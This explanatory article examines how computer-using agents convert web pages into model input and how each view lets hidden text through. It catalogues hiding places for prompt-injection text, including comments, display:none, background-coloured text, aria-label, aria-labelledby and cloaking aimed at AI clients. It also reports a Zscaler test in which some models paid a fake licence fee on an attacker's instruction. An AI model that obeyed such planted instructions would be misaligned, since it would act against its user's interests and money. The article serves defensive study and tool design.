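# How observation preprocessing affects the security and reviewability of computer-using agents

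## How a screen becomes model input

A computer-using agent is a program in which a language model operates a browser or a whole desktop on a user's behalf, for example to book a flight or fill in a form. The model receives the screen's contents only through ordinary software, which captures the page, converts it into text or an image, and passes the result to the model with the user's request. Everything about the current page or screen that reaches the model at one step is the *observation*, and the software steps that produce it are *preprocessing*. The same page can be presented as raw HTML, plain text, Markdown, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, and each of these forms is a *view* of the page.

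Developers pick a view mainly to save money or to help the agent click the right element. That choice also determines which text on a page can reach the model, and strangers write a lot of the text on web pages.

### The loop

Agents work in a cycle, which *GapLeak* (2026), a paper on privacy risks in web agents, describes as observe, plan, act. The agent captures the browser's state, the model reads that state along with the task and picks an action, and automation software carries it out. The cycle repeats until the task is finished.

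The commercial systems follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide to a desktop agent that works from screenshots, describes a model that requests actions, such as a click at certain coordinates, but never connects to the computer. The developer's application performs each action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model. Google's *Computer use* describes the same arrangement, except that the application also sends the page's address with each screenshot and the model attaches a short statement of intent to each action.

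At every step, the page reaches the model through the developer's code, which can be very short. In a toy example that OpenAI offers developers, an agent fills in a visitor-badge form. The model receives no image, only the output of a function named `read_page`, which returns the text of the page body and a hand-written list of two controls. A developer who replaced the one-line text-extraction call with a different one could change what the model receives without any change to the website.

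*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark that runs agents on old and new designs of the same websites, describes preprocessing as an observation function *O*. If the true state of the page is *s*, the model receives *o* = *O*(*s*) as HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot or a "set-of-marks" (a screenshot with numbered boxes, so that the model can refer to elements by number). The model produces its next output from the latest observation and its own earlier outputs. The input usually leaves out older observations, because several whole pages can exceed the model's input limit or confuse it.

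If two pages *s* and *s′* differ but *O*(*s*) = *O*(*s′*), then, given the same request and the same earlier outputs, the model has no basis for treating them differently. This protects the user when the only difference is an attacker's hidden sentence, but it can cost the user money when the only difference is a notice that the shop accepts no returns.

### From server to model

A server sends a web page as HTML markup, which the browser parses into the *DOM* (document object model), its internal tree of the page's elements, attributes and text. According to web.dev's guide *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint*, the browser then processes the style rules into a second tree, combines the two into a "render tree", computes the position and size of every box, and paints pixels. A *screenshot* is a copy of those pixels. *OCR* (optical character recognition) can convert lettering in a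 screenshot into text, but many models now take the image directly.

The DOM and the pixels each contain content that the other lacks. *The rendering pipeline*, a short tutorial, gives an example of each case. An element with the style `display:none` stays in the DOM, but the browser never paints it. A euro sign that a style rule places before a price appears on the screen but has no DOM node.

Browsers also derive an *accessibility tree* from the DOM, for screen readers and other assistive software. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, each object in the tree has a name, a description, a role and a state. The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of a "Post Comment" button, which becomes an object with the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable". The name usually matches the words on the screen, but the page's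 author can set a different one with the `aria-label` attribute.

Most desktop applications don't use a DOM. They expose their controls through the operating system's accessibility interface, so a desktop agent usually has to choose between the accessibility tree and a screenshot. *The Accessibility Tree*, from web.dev, explains that browsers need an extra translation step only because they are themselves platforms for the applications inside them.

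Here is a fragment of a shop page as HTML:

```html
<h2>Desk lamp</h2>
<!-- Template last edited in March -->
<img src="lamp.png" alt="Brass lamp, switched on">
<button aria-label="Add desk lamp to basket">Buy</button>
```

As an accessibility tree, written out as text with a reference number for each element, it might look like this:

```
heading "Desk lamp" [ref_1]
image "Brass lamp, switched on" [ref_2]
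button "Add desk lamp to basket" [ref_3]
```

A screenshot of the page would show the words "Desk lamp" in large type, a photograph of a brass lamp with a small sticker in one corner reading "Clearance: no returns", and a grey "Buy" button.

Four lines of markup are enough to produce several differences between the views. The remark about the template appears only in the HTML. The button has one label on the screen and another in the tree. The sticker, the one thing a buyer would want to know about, exists only as pixels in `lamp.png`, so it is missing from both text views.

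Developers give a model the accessibility tree, even though it can omit content visible on the screen, mostly because real HTML is far longer. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which reports on a year of running a commercial browser agent, gives the example of a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that took more than 100 lines of HTML but two entries in the tree. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the guide to an agent that can read pages as trees or screenshots, notes that the tree of a typical page also often uses fewer tokens (the units of text in which providers bill) than a screenshot. The guide still recommends screenshots when layout or images matter, and for content the browser draws on a "canvas", which often has no useful entry in the tree.

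*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) centres on the point that agents reuse formats that engineers built for other users: screenshots for people, the DOM for scripts, and the accessibility tree for assistive software. The browser tracks which site each frame belongs to and what each element can do, but much of that information is lost in conversion. A third-party advertisement and the site's own checkout button both reach the model as text, or as regions of one image.

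### The attacker's position

*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it depart from the user's task. It works because applications combine the developer's instructions with third-party data in a single natural-language context, and no reliable mechanism preserves the boundary between the two, as Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). A person who finds an order to "the assistant" in a product review will think it odd and ignore it, but an agent receives that order in the same text as the user's own instructions.

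The attacker here is weak in most respects. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) assume a remote attacker who cannot touch the agent's code or the user's request, or observe the model's reasoning, but who can post comments and reviews, place advertisements, or write in forum threads, emails and shared documents. Iqbal similarly assumes a third party who controls some of the page and has no special access to the user, the agent or the site. He also assumes that the attacker's content may be hidden from view and still reach the agent, which Shapira and colleagues leave out of their threat model.

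That addition matters for preprocessing because different people can hide text in different places. Someone who can only post comments usually cannot write an HTML comment or set a font colour, since most sites strip markup from visitors' posts to stop injected scripts. Plain text still gets through, as Iqbal points out, and it is enough to inject instructions into an agent's input. An advertiser, or a company whose script the site embeds, has much more freedom to hide text.

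People do hide injected commands in web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for phrases typical of such commands, checked the matches by hand and confirmed 15,387 instances, 87% of which they counted as invisible to a human visitor. About half of the instances, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, which travel with a page but belong to neither its DOM nor its display, so an agent that reads pages through the DOM or by screenshot never receives them. The 4,608 instances inside HTML elements are more relevant to such agents. When the researchers loaded those pages, 2,703 instances were hidden and 236 were visible; nearly all the rest had disappeared, perhaps because some sites serve automated browsers a different page. The researchers also defined "hidden" broadly. They included text outside the visible part of the window and text with a contrast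 ratio below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum for body text, although many people read text fainter than that every day.

Site operators had placed 78% of these instances on their own pages, often to confuse scrapers, assert copyright or catch bots, so most were not attacks on somebody's shopping agent. Only 13 were attempts to extract data. But a search for stock phrases can easily miss injections phrased as helpful guidance for the task at hand, such as those Shapira and colleagues built and tested to expose the weakness. The survey is good evidence about where people hide text for machines, and much weaker evidence about how many skilled attackers there are.

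### Three readers of one page

Three parties end up reading some version of the page, and it helps to give their versions letters:

- **H** is what the display shows to the user.
- **T** is the converted input that the model receives.
- **L** is what the log shows to a reviewer who later has to work out why the agent acted.

A *view mismatch* is content that one of these readers gets and another does not. Three combinations cause most of the trouble.

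A hidden instruction is content in T but not in H. Vardanyan recounts the best-known case, in which the security team at the browser company Brave hid instructions for Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, in white text on a white background and in HTML comments. The user had asked only for a summary of the page. The same gap also occurs outside web browsing. *When Skills Lie* (2026) examines "skills", which are instruction files that users install for their agents. It describes a person who approves a file because its rendered page looks clean. The model also receives a comment that the rendering omits, so the person could not have found it by reading the page more carefully.

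When content is in H but not in T, the agent can miss a warning, such as the sticker on the lamp. Shapira and colleagues note that agents relying only on the DOM may fail to understand images and advertisements. Vardanyan adds that if the tree does not reflect which elements are on top, the agent may click a background button while a dialog covers it. Agents also overlook notices for other reasons. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), an agent that checked websites for manipulative design found only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information, even though it had screenshots. Some of that information was in sections that nobody had expanded, so it was in neither H nor T. Some of it, such as disguised links, may well have reached the model without being recognized, in which case better preprocessing would not have helped.

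When content is in T but not in L, nobody can trace the action it causes back to it. OpenAI advises people who try its sample application to inspect the actions, the screenshots and the final state, which is sensible for an agent that works from screenshots. If the agent works from page text, the same kind of log can leave out the sentence that triggered an action, so the reviewer sees an unexplained click on a page that looks harmless. The intent statements in Google's system help only partly, because they record the model's account of its purpose and not the content it received. A log can also include content the model never received. If it stores a full screenshot but the model received a pruned tree, the reviewer may blame the model for ignoring a warning that was only in the screenshot.

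### The question, and a page to test it on

Can anyone rely for security on a step that developers built for cost or accuracy?

Preprocessing can arguably serve as a security measure. A converter that removes HTML comments to save tokens also removes any instructions inside them, however they are worded. Iqbal wants oversight of agents to happen in code like this, which does not follow instructions in page content. But the rule was not designed to stop attacks. It covers only the hiding places that happened to use too many tokens or hold nothing useful, it may discard warnings too, and a developer who later tunes the converter for accuracy can let hidden instructions back in without noticing. Vendors do not rely on this filtering. Anthropic tells developers to treat everything a page supplies as untrusted, and runs separate classifiers on page text and screenshots to flag injections.

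A test page makes the question concrete. Take a page with eight marker sentences, each stating a different harmless fact (the harbour clock is green, the ferry has two decks), and each in a different place:

| Marker | Where the sentence sits | Does the user see it? | Who could put it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML-comment | in a comment in the markup | no | someone who controls the markup |
| display:none | in a paragraph with that style | no | someone who controls the markup |
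| background-colour | in text of exactly the background colour | no, unless the user selects it | someone who controls the markup |
| aria-label | in a button's `aria-label` | no | someone who controls the markup |
| alt-text | in an image's alternative text | not normally | on some sites, anyone who uploads an image |
| image-text | in faint lettering inside an image | barely | anyone who can get an image onto the page |
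| below-the-fold | in plain text below the visible part of the page | after scrolling | anyone whose text lands far enough down |
| user-comment | in an ordinary visible comment | yes | anyone who can post |

The third column applies to sighted users. Screen readers read the aria-label and alt-text markers aloud, so those two are not hidden from blind users.

Whether an agent receives text below the fold without scrolling depends on how it observes the page. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Whose Agent Are You?* that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before the text enters an observation, whereas one that reads the DOM or the accessibility tree may receive it at once. The agent in *WebOperator* (2025) passes the model the whole tree when the page is short and only the visible part when the page is long. An attacker's sentence could therefore drop out of the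 model's input if other users post enough comments above it to lengthen the page and push the sentence out of view.

To run the test, the tester converts the page and searches the resulting observation for the eight sentences. Asking the agent what it read is less reliable, since a model can leave out a sentence it received. Finding a sentence in the observation shows only that the text got through. Whether a model would obey an instruction in the same spot depends on the model and on how the view presents the text, but an instruction that never enters any observation cannot steer the agent.

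## Text extracted from HTML

Giving a model a web page takes the least computation when the page isn't rendered. A program downloads the HTML and either passes it on unchanged or first reduces it to plain text or Markdown, a notation that marks headings, links and images with a few punctuation characters. Research assistants and coding agents often read pages this way, and some agents that work in a real browser can too. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic's browser extension of the same name has one tool that returns a page's raw text and others that return an element tree or a screenshot.

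Converting a page from HTML to Markdown before a model reads it can greatly reduce the number of tokens the model has to process. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, said that one of its own blog posts takes 16,180 tokens as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown, according to Search Engine Journal.

### Inside a fetch tool

*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025) describes how Anthropic's coding assistant reads a web page, based on observing the program as it runs. The tool takes a web address and a question. It checks with an Anthropic server that fetching from the domain is allowed, downloads the HTML (or reuses a copy up to 15 minutes old), converts it to Markdown with an open-source library named Turndown, and cuts the result off at 100 KB. A small, fast model then answers the question from that text, and the main model receives only the answer.

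Shilkov thinks this design gives some protection, since an attacker has to get an instruction past the small model and then have the main model follow a paraphrase of it. That's plausible, but the prompt he recovered doesn't tell the small model to ignore instructions in the page. It calls for a concise answer based only on the content, limits the length of quotations and forbids song lyrics. An attacker who only wants to give the main model false information doesn't need to get a command through, because an accurate summary of a false page is enough.

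The extra model also makes review harder. If the log contains only the small model's answer, a reviewer can't tell whether an error in that answer came from the page or from the model.

### Why hidden text survives

When a program parses HTML, the words between the tags become *text nodes*. A comment becomes a different kind of node, and an attribute such as `alt` or `aria-label` is a property of its element. A basic extractor joins only the text nodes. It ignores the style rules, so its output doesn't distinguish visible text from text that a browser would hide or paint white on white.

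Take this fragment:

```html
<p>Boats leave on the hour.</p>
<p style="display:none">The harbour clock is green.</p>
<!-- The ferry has two decks. -->
<img src="quay.png" alt="The quay is granite.">
```

A text-node extractor returns two sentences, with nothing to show that a visitor would see only one of them:

```
Boats leave on the hour.
The harbour clock is green.
```

Most of the variation between extractors comes from a few defaults. MDN's *Node* compares two browser properties, `textContent` and `innerText`. `textContent` joins the text of every element, including scripts and stylesheets, but omits comments. `innerText` takes styling into account and leaves out hidden elements, so it needs an up-to-date page layout. That layout can be slow to compute, and a tool that only downloads HTML never has one.

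Beautiful Soup, a popular Python library for reading HTML, omits comments and stylesheets from its text by default (Richardson, *Some tags never contain 'text' per the HTML spec*). Since version 4.9.0, it has also omitted the contents of scripts when extracting a whole page's text (Richardson, 2021). Turndown, by contrast, removes no elements by default and outputs the text inside any element it has no rule for.

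The treatment of scripts matters because many sites put a block of *JSON-LD* in a script element. This block is a machine-readable description of the page, meant for search engines, and browsers never display it. According to Cloudflare's *How it works*, the company's conversion service discards other scripts but appends this block to the end of the Markdown. It also extracts the page's title and description tags. The output can therefore include text that visitors never see, which a developer might not expect from a converter that drops scripts and the page's head.

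### The eight markers

Here is what happens to the eight sentences on the test page, assuming default settings and a server that includes all the text in the HTML:

| Marker | Raw HTML | Text nodes | `innerText` | Markdown (Turndown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML-comment | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| display:none | kept | kept | lost | kept |
| background-colour | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| aria-label | kept | lost | lost | lost |
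| alt-text | kept | lost | lost | kept |
| image-text | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| below-the-fold | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| user-comment | kept | kept | kept | kept |

Raw HTML contains everything except the lettering inside the image. It also contains some evidence of concealment, since a model or a reviewer can see comment marks and inline styles. But if the rule that hides the text is in a separate stylesheet, the HTML shows only a class name.

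Plain text drops three of the hidden markers and keeps two, but without the markup that showed those two were hidden. The sentence in the `display:none` paragraph now looks like the timetable next to it. That may be one reason why models in an experiment by Khodayari and colleagues obeyed injections more often in plain text than in views that kept the page's structure.

Converting a page to Markdown instead of plain text restores the alt-text marker, because Markdown's image notation includes the alternative text. On some sites, anyone who uploads a picture can write that text, so a developer who switches from plain text to Markdown to preserve headings and links also gives strangers another way to put text in front of the model. Whether the alternative text is kept depends on the converter's settings. *From html2text*, turbohtml's migration guide, lists options to output an image as Markdown,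 as bare alternative text, as HTML or not at all.

The user-comment marker, the one that the weakest attacker can plant, survives all four conversions. Comments can still be missing from the extracted text. Many sites load them by script after the page arrives, so a tool that doesn't run scripts never gets them. Some tools also try to isolate the main article first, as a browser's reader mode does, and this can remove comments. Mozilla's code for deciding whether a page suits reader mode, published on Searchfox, treats elements with names like "comment", "disqus" or "footer" as unlikely to be part of an article, and the extractor contains the same list. The list relies on common naming habits, so it misses comment sections with other names.

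Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, ran a small test of this kind with instructions instead of harmless facts. He published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI readers. One was a visible note, and he hid the others in a comment, a `display:none` block, white text on a white background, an image's alternative text and a one-pixel element. The comment and the alternative text never reached a model. The other four instructions arrived as ordinary page text, which matches the text-node column above.

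Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, including through an agent that could write files and send email. Each time the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. The test covered only one page on one person's home system, and an instruction on a bin-collection page to email out configuration files is easy to recognise. Saxton relies on a separate program, rather than the refusals or the extractor, to block any action that writes, sends or runs something once the agent has read a web page.

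### Where people hide instructions on real pages

The defaults look more protective against the injections already on the web. Of the 15,387 that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 10,779 (70%) were in places that browsers don't display. Of these, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, 1,996 in structured data such as JSON-LD, 675 in comments and 221 in page metadata.

An agent that reads only rendered pages or Beautiful Soup's plain text receives practically none of the 10,779 injections. Headers reach a model only if a tool passes on the server's complete response, which fetch tools have little reason to do. So a developer who thinks only about token costs can discard more than two-thirds of the known injections, even if they have never heard of prompt injection.

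The figure makes preprocessing look like a better safety layer than it is. The researchers concluded that most of these instructions target crawlers and data scrapers, which do process headers and metadata. Somebody who wants to mislead a shopping agent has no reason to put the instruction where shopping agents don't look. The share of headers also depends partly on how the researchers searched. They added 3,312 injections by querying Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for the telltale phrases. In the data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and the only part they used to estimate prevalence, site operators' headers accounted for 5,408 of 12,075 injections, or 45%, compared with 51% overall.

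For the 2,703 injections that they found hidden inside ordinary HTML elements, the researchers recorded the technique:

| Technique | Injections | Does `innerText` remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast with the background (below 4.5 to 1) | 2,397 | no |
| Another element covers the text | 1,860 | no |
| Outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 | no |
| Font size of one pixel or less | 1,358 | no |
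| Element one pixel or less in width or height | 851 | no |
| `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | 281 | yes |
| Clipped or masked | 108 | no |
| Placed behind other layers | 29 | no |
| Fully transparent | 20 | no |
| Moved far off-screen | 20 | no |

Raw HTML, text-node extraction and Turndown's defaults keep the text hidden by all of these techniques. `innerText` removes only the sixth row, which accounts for at most about a tenth of the hidden injections, even though `display:none` is the standard way to hide something on a web page. The other techniques leave the text in the page's layout, and `innerText` doesn't check whether a person could read it there.

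The counts overlap and add up to 8,726, or about three techniques per injection. The most common combination was tiny text in a faint colour underneath another element. The researchers defined "hidden" broadly, so some cases are probably accidents, such as a cookie banner that covers a paragraph, but accidentally hidden text gets through extraction in the same way.

### A malicious campaign

Few of the injections in that survey were attempts at theft, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from the security company Zscaler, describes one. Attackers built a website that looked like the documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would find it. They claimed in the page's JSON-LD that the agent could fix an error only by buying a $3 developer licence, and repeated the claim in a text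 block that a style rule moved far off-screen.

Conversion affects the two copies differently. Beautiful Soup drops the JSON-LD, Cloudflare's service appends it to the Markdown, and `textContent` and Turndown's defaults mix it into the page text. The off-screen block survives all four, as well as `innerText`. Off-screen positioning was among the rarest techniques in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, with 20 cases, so a developer who ranked the threats by frequency would have put it last.

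Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it on the site in a sandbox with 26 models. Two versions of Llama and two of Gemini paid. Zscaler suggests that agents may give structured data more weight than ordinary page text, but the test can't confirm this because Zscaler doesn't say which view of the page the models received or report separate tests of the two copies. There is also no evidence that any agent outside the sandbox paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks these payments may have come from earlier attacks.

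The scheme didn't depend on hiding the text. The attackers were trying to cheat human developers too, so a person who opened the site in a browser would also have found an offer to sell a licence.

A second site impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and used hidden text to present itself as the official address. When Zscaler gave the models the real site for comparison, none rated the fake as legitimate. Without the real site, one model rated the fake as legitimate when it appeared among other search results, and a different model did so when it was given only the fake.

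### When the server sends agents a different page

The agent may not receive the same HTML as the user's browser, although everything so far has assumed that it does. Each page request includes a *User-Agent* line naming the software that made it, and a server can respond to "ChatGPT-User" differently from Chrome. Sending different content to different kinds of visitor is called *cloaking*. Spammers have long done it to search engines, but a person who clicked on the search result would land on the real page and could notice the trick. Someone who reads only an agent's answer sees neither version, so they don't have that chance to notice.

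In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (November 2026), Chen, Chen and Karray measured how often this happens. They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 identities, including AI agents, search crawlers, Firefox and an invented research bot. The requests otherwise imitated Chrome, except that one identity also asked for Markdown, so a difference in the response would normally be due to the name.

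The difficulty is that pages change anyway. Headlines rotate and advertisements differ from one minute to the next. A simple comparison of two fetches, both made as Chrome, found a "difference" on 7.2% of sites, roughly as many as for the AI names. The researchers therefore fetched each page as Chrome at the start and end of a short window, and under the other names in random order in between. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two Chrome copies, *a* is the agent's copy, and δ measures how much two texts differ on a scale from 0 to 1, their measure of change is

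Δ = min(δ(*r*₁, *a*), δ(*r*₂, *a*)) − δ(*r*₁, *r*₂).

Δ is the difference between the agent's copy and whichever Chrome copy it resembles more, minus the page's own variation. A single added sentence barely changes Δ on a long page, so the method also counted words in sentences that neither Chrome copy contained, including hidden text and comments. The thresholds were set so that a third Chrome copy, fetched at a random point in the window, would raise a false alarm on no more than 1% of sites. The method found 97% of the changes planted in test pages.

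Sites refused AI clients far more often than they deceived them. Depending on which AI name the client used, 17.7% to 27.8% of sites refused a request that they would have served to Chrome. Between 3.2% and 4.6% sent altered content, but 2.9% also did so for the invented research bot, so most of the alterations had nothing to do with AI.

Only four sites had text addressed to AI systems that they sent to AI identities but not to browsers. Two provided documentation for coding agents, and a third had added an introduction for AI readers to its documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI identities a page containing sponsored text from a bank, which it did not send to browsers or to a request in Googlebot's name. Browsers also receive most text written for agents. Of the 77 sites where the version sent to AI identities matched the researchers' list of agent-directed phrases,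 76 sent the same text to browsers.

A more common route is a separate version of the page that people could open but normally don't. Some servers provide Markdown when a program asks for it, and Cloudflare can convert pages for a site, in which case the agent's developer never receives the original HTML. Chen and colleagues found 19 sites whose Markdown versions addressed AI systems, and three of those sites tried to steer the systems. One company's version told AI assistants how to describe the company. About 70 sites gave similar directions in `llms.txt`, a public file that a site can provide for language models.

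These numbers are reassuring about popular sites but are weaker evidence about malicious ones. The main sample came from the 10,000 most visited domains, which are unlikely to include a scam like the fake Python library, although the researchers also tested a smaller sample of less popular sites. They could not send requests from the AI companies' own network addresses, so a site that checks the address as well as the name could have shown its special content only to genuine agents. They did ask Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve 326 pages, including 180 that had refused their imitation of it, and it retrieved 77% of those 180. The refusal rates therefore overstate how often sites refuse at least one company's agent.

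In tests where six models received a site's error or block page instead of the real one, their answers almost always changed in ways that mattered. Someone who later checks such an answer by opening the same address in Chrome will find a normal page and may conclude that the model made things up. To rule out fabrication, the log has to contain the response the agent received and the name the agent gave in its request.

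## Accessibility trees

Unlike a program that only downloads HTML, an agent in a running browser can request the accessibility tree. The tree takes the page's styles into account, so it omits some of the hidden text that a plain-text extractor passes on. It also includes labels that authors write for screen readers and that sighted users never see.

### What the browser leaves out

To build the tree, the browser selects which DOM elements to expose and computes a role and a name for each. Comments and scripts never enter the tree.

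Web authors can keep other content out of the tree in two ways. The styles `display:none` and `visibility:hidden` remove an element from both the screen and the tree. The attribute `aria-hidden="true"` removes it from the tree only, as a table in the University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques* shows. Web authors normally use this attribute for decoration, or for text that a screen reader would otherwise read twice. If someone applied it to the words "no returns", a shopper would see the warning but an agent working from the tree would not.

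Most other ways of hiding text leave it in the tree. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft from the consortium that sets web standards, notes that browsers still expose text that is fully transparent, off-screen or behind another object. The draft doesn't count text in the background colour as hidden either. The tree is therefore about as effective as `innerText` against the hidden injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on real pages. `innerText` removes at most about a tenth of them.

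### How an element gets its name

The *accessible name* is the text label that the tree gives an element. It contains no markup, and the draft sets no maximum length. Leaving aside a special case for form controls inside labels, the browser works through these steps:

1. If the element is hidden and no label refers to it, the name is empty.
2. If the attribute `aria-labelledby` points to other elements, the browser joins their text.
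3. Otherwise, it uses the value of `aria-label`.
4. Otherwise, it uses a label that HTML provides, such as an image's `alt` text or a form field's `<label>`.
5. Otherwise, if the role allows it, the browser uses the text inside the element, including any text that a style rule adds before or after it.
6. If nothing else has produced a name, it uses the tooltip in the `title` attribute.

The browser stops at the first step that produces a name. An `aria-label` therefore takes precedence over the text shown on a button. Developers can use this to give the name "Close" to a button that shows only a cross. But the browser doesn't check that the label matches what is on the screen, so a button that shows "Cancel" can have the name "Confirm order".

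Ordinary forms contain harmless mismatches of this kind. In Vardanyan's example, the "Total Weight (kg)" field has an asterisk beside its label. The asterisk has an `aria-label`, so the field's name in the tree is "Total Weight (kg) Required question". The field's markup also contains the words "Your answer", but they have `aria-hidden="true"` and don't appear in the tree. A check that flagged every difference between the screen and the tree would flag this field twice.

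The second step has a consequence that a developer might not expect. Authors can use `aria-labelledby` to name one element after another that is hidden, and the browser must then include the hidden text. Take this markup:

```html
<button aria-labelledby="note">Buy</button>
<p id="note" style="display:none">The harbour clock is green.</p>
```

The hidden paragraph has no entry of its own in the tree, but the button's name is "The harbour clock is green." An attacker who controls the markup can therefore get a hidden paragraph's text into the tree by adding one attribute.

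Browsers have also differed in how much hidden text they include. Igalia's *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III* (2023), by a developer who worked on this part of Chrome, describes a test with four letters inside a hidden label. Safari's engine computed the name "d", Chrome "bcd" and Firefox "abcd". The people maintaining the standard considered using `innerText` for such labels, but it returns nothing for text under `visibility:hidden`, and existing sites relied on those names. They decided to include everything inside the hidden label, and Chrome changed to match. An older log from one browser may therefore differ from what another browser produces for the same page.

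### The eight markers

Here is what happens to the sentences on the test page, with the plain-text extractor for comparison:

| Marker | Plain text (text nodes) | Accessibility tree | Where it appears in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML-comment | lost | lost | nowhere |
| display:none | kept | lost | nowhere, unless a label refers to it |
| background-colour | kept | kept | as ordinary text |
| aria-label | lost | kept | as the button's name |
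| alt-text | lost | kept | as the image's name |
| image-text | lost | lost | nowhere |
| below-the-fold | kept | kept | as ordinary text |
| user-comment | kept | kept | as ordinary text |

The plain text contains two sentences that sighted users don't normally see. The accessibility tree leaves out one of them but adds two others, so a developer who switches to the tree because it reflects the page's styles ends up with three.

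An ordinary visitor can usually write only one of the two added sentences, the alternative text, since an `aria-label` requires control of the markup.

The tree preserves some context that plain text loses. An instruction in a button's `aria-label` appears as the button's name, and a three-sentence name looks odd to a reviewer. But white text on a white background looks the same in the tree as the paragraph next to it.

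### How agent tools filter the tree

According to documentation for an older Playwright interface, most of a browser's internal accessibility tree never reaches a screen reader, because the operating system's format or the screen reader itself filters it out. Agent tools also select which parts of the tree to keep, and their selections differ.

BrowserGym is an open-source framework for testing web agents. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) explains that it gets the accessibility tree from Chrome, drops nodes that have no accessible content and writes each remaining node as an identifier, role, name and value. It also removes "generic" wrapper elements that have no properties of their own. BrowserGym's release notes, republished by Safety CLI, describe extra information for each element, including a bounding box and a visibility score from 0 to 1.

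**OSWorld**, a 2024 benchmark in which agents operate a desktop, reads the operating system's tree. On Linux, its original baseline code keeps only nodes that the system reports as both "visible" and "showing" and that have a positive size and some text. It then truncates the result at a token limit.

Playwright, Microsoft's browser-automation library, has a server that gives agents the accessibility tree as an indented list. Playwright's *Snapshots* shows that every exposed node, including plain text containers, gets a reference number. An agent can also request one part of the tree, limit its depth, or search for a phrase and receive only the matches and a few surrounding lines.

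**Simular** makes software for desktop agents. Its documented function for capturing an accessibility tree keeps invisible nodes by default but has an option to drop them.

| | BrowserGym | OSWorld baseline (Linux) | Playwright for agents | Simular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible nodes | omits what Chrome hides; can label the rest | removes | keeps nodes that are exposed or visible on the screen | keeps by default; can remove |
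| Off-screen nodes | keeps | removes | keeps | keeps by default |
| Covered nodes | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps by default |
| Main attributes | role, name, value; optional visibility labels | role, name, text, description, position, size | role, name, states, link addresses; optional boxes | descriptions, help text, enabled and visible states |
| Truncation | left to the agent's developer | token limit, 10,000 by default | optional depth limit, subtree or search | none by default |

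Only the OSWorld baseline removes the below-the-fold marker by default, and none of the four has a check for text that is the same colour as its background. TinyFish, which sells web agents, cites a bug report about Playwright snapshots that include elements behind a dialog. An agent may try to click these elements.

Playwright's rules have also changed. A 2025 code change, *chore(breaking): do not include hidden elements in aria snapshot (#35684)*, made snapshots skip invisible elements that have no children, such as a button with zero width and height. *Playwright Accessibility Snapshot Format*, a set of third-party notes on the source code, describes a wider rule for agents, which keeps any node that is in the accessibility tree *or* visible on the screen. Under that rule, snapshots include the zero-size button and visible text marked `aria-hidden`. The mode for software tests includes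 fewer nodes, so a reviewer who uses it to recreate an agent's observation may not find the sentence the agent acted on.

Copies of such code can introduce further differences. Docs.rs' *browser-use 0.2.3* contains the source of a small Rust library modelled on Playwright's snapshots (it is separate from the popular Python library of the same name). The code treats an element as visible if its box has a width and a height. Text under `visibility:hidden` still occupies a box, so the library passes it to the model even though browsers leave it out of their trees. The library also names a button by its tooltip, if it has one, rather than its printed text, which reverses the standard's order. When the two differ, it keeps the printed text as a separate entry, so the model receives both.

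Kwon and Lee changed BrowserGym's filter in three ways for *Region4Web*, a method that groups a page's elements by purpose. One change gave nodes identifiers that stay the same as the page changes, which also helps a reviewer follow one element through a log. Another kept a generic wrapper if at least two of its branches contain something visible. Without such wrappers, the contents of separate boxes can end up in one flat list, making it harder to tell where a product description ends and a stranger's comment begins.

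The third change added web addresses to links and images that have no name. This helps an agent identify an icon, but it also passes on text that users rarely read. Playwright also includes addresses, as its *Snapshot testing* shows. Many sites let anyone post a link with words in its address, so a commenter who can't set an `aria-label` may still be able to add text that appears in the tree but not on the page.

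### Marking nodes and removing them

A tool that detects an invisible node can either remove it or mark it and keep it. Chromium's *Offscreen, Invisible and Size* explains that Chrome keeps a node in the tree but labels it "offscreen" when its surroundings clip it completely or it has scrolled out of view. BrowserGym can similarly print "visible" beside a node.

Removing a node gives a stronger guarantee than marking it, because marking works only if the model interprets the label correctly. But a marked node remains in the observation, so a reviewer can see both its text and its label. If the tool removes a node by mistake, the log may contain no record of it.

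Mistakes are common enough that Simular warns developers about the option. On macOS, its filter relies on an attribute that Chrome sets based on how it assembles the page for display. Chrome reports many ordinary links as invisible, so the filter can silently drop much of a page's content. Other macOS applications don't provide the attribute at all. On Windows, according to Simular, "visible" means the system doesn't report the element as off-screen, and on Linux it combines the same two states that the OSWorld baseline checks. The same setting can therefore remove different text on each operating system.

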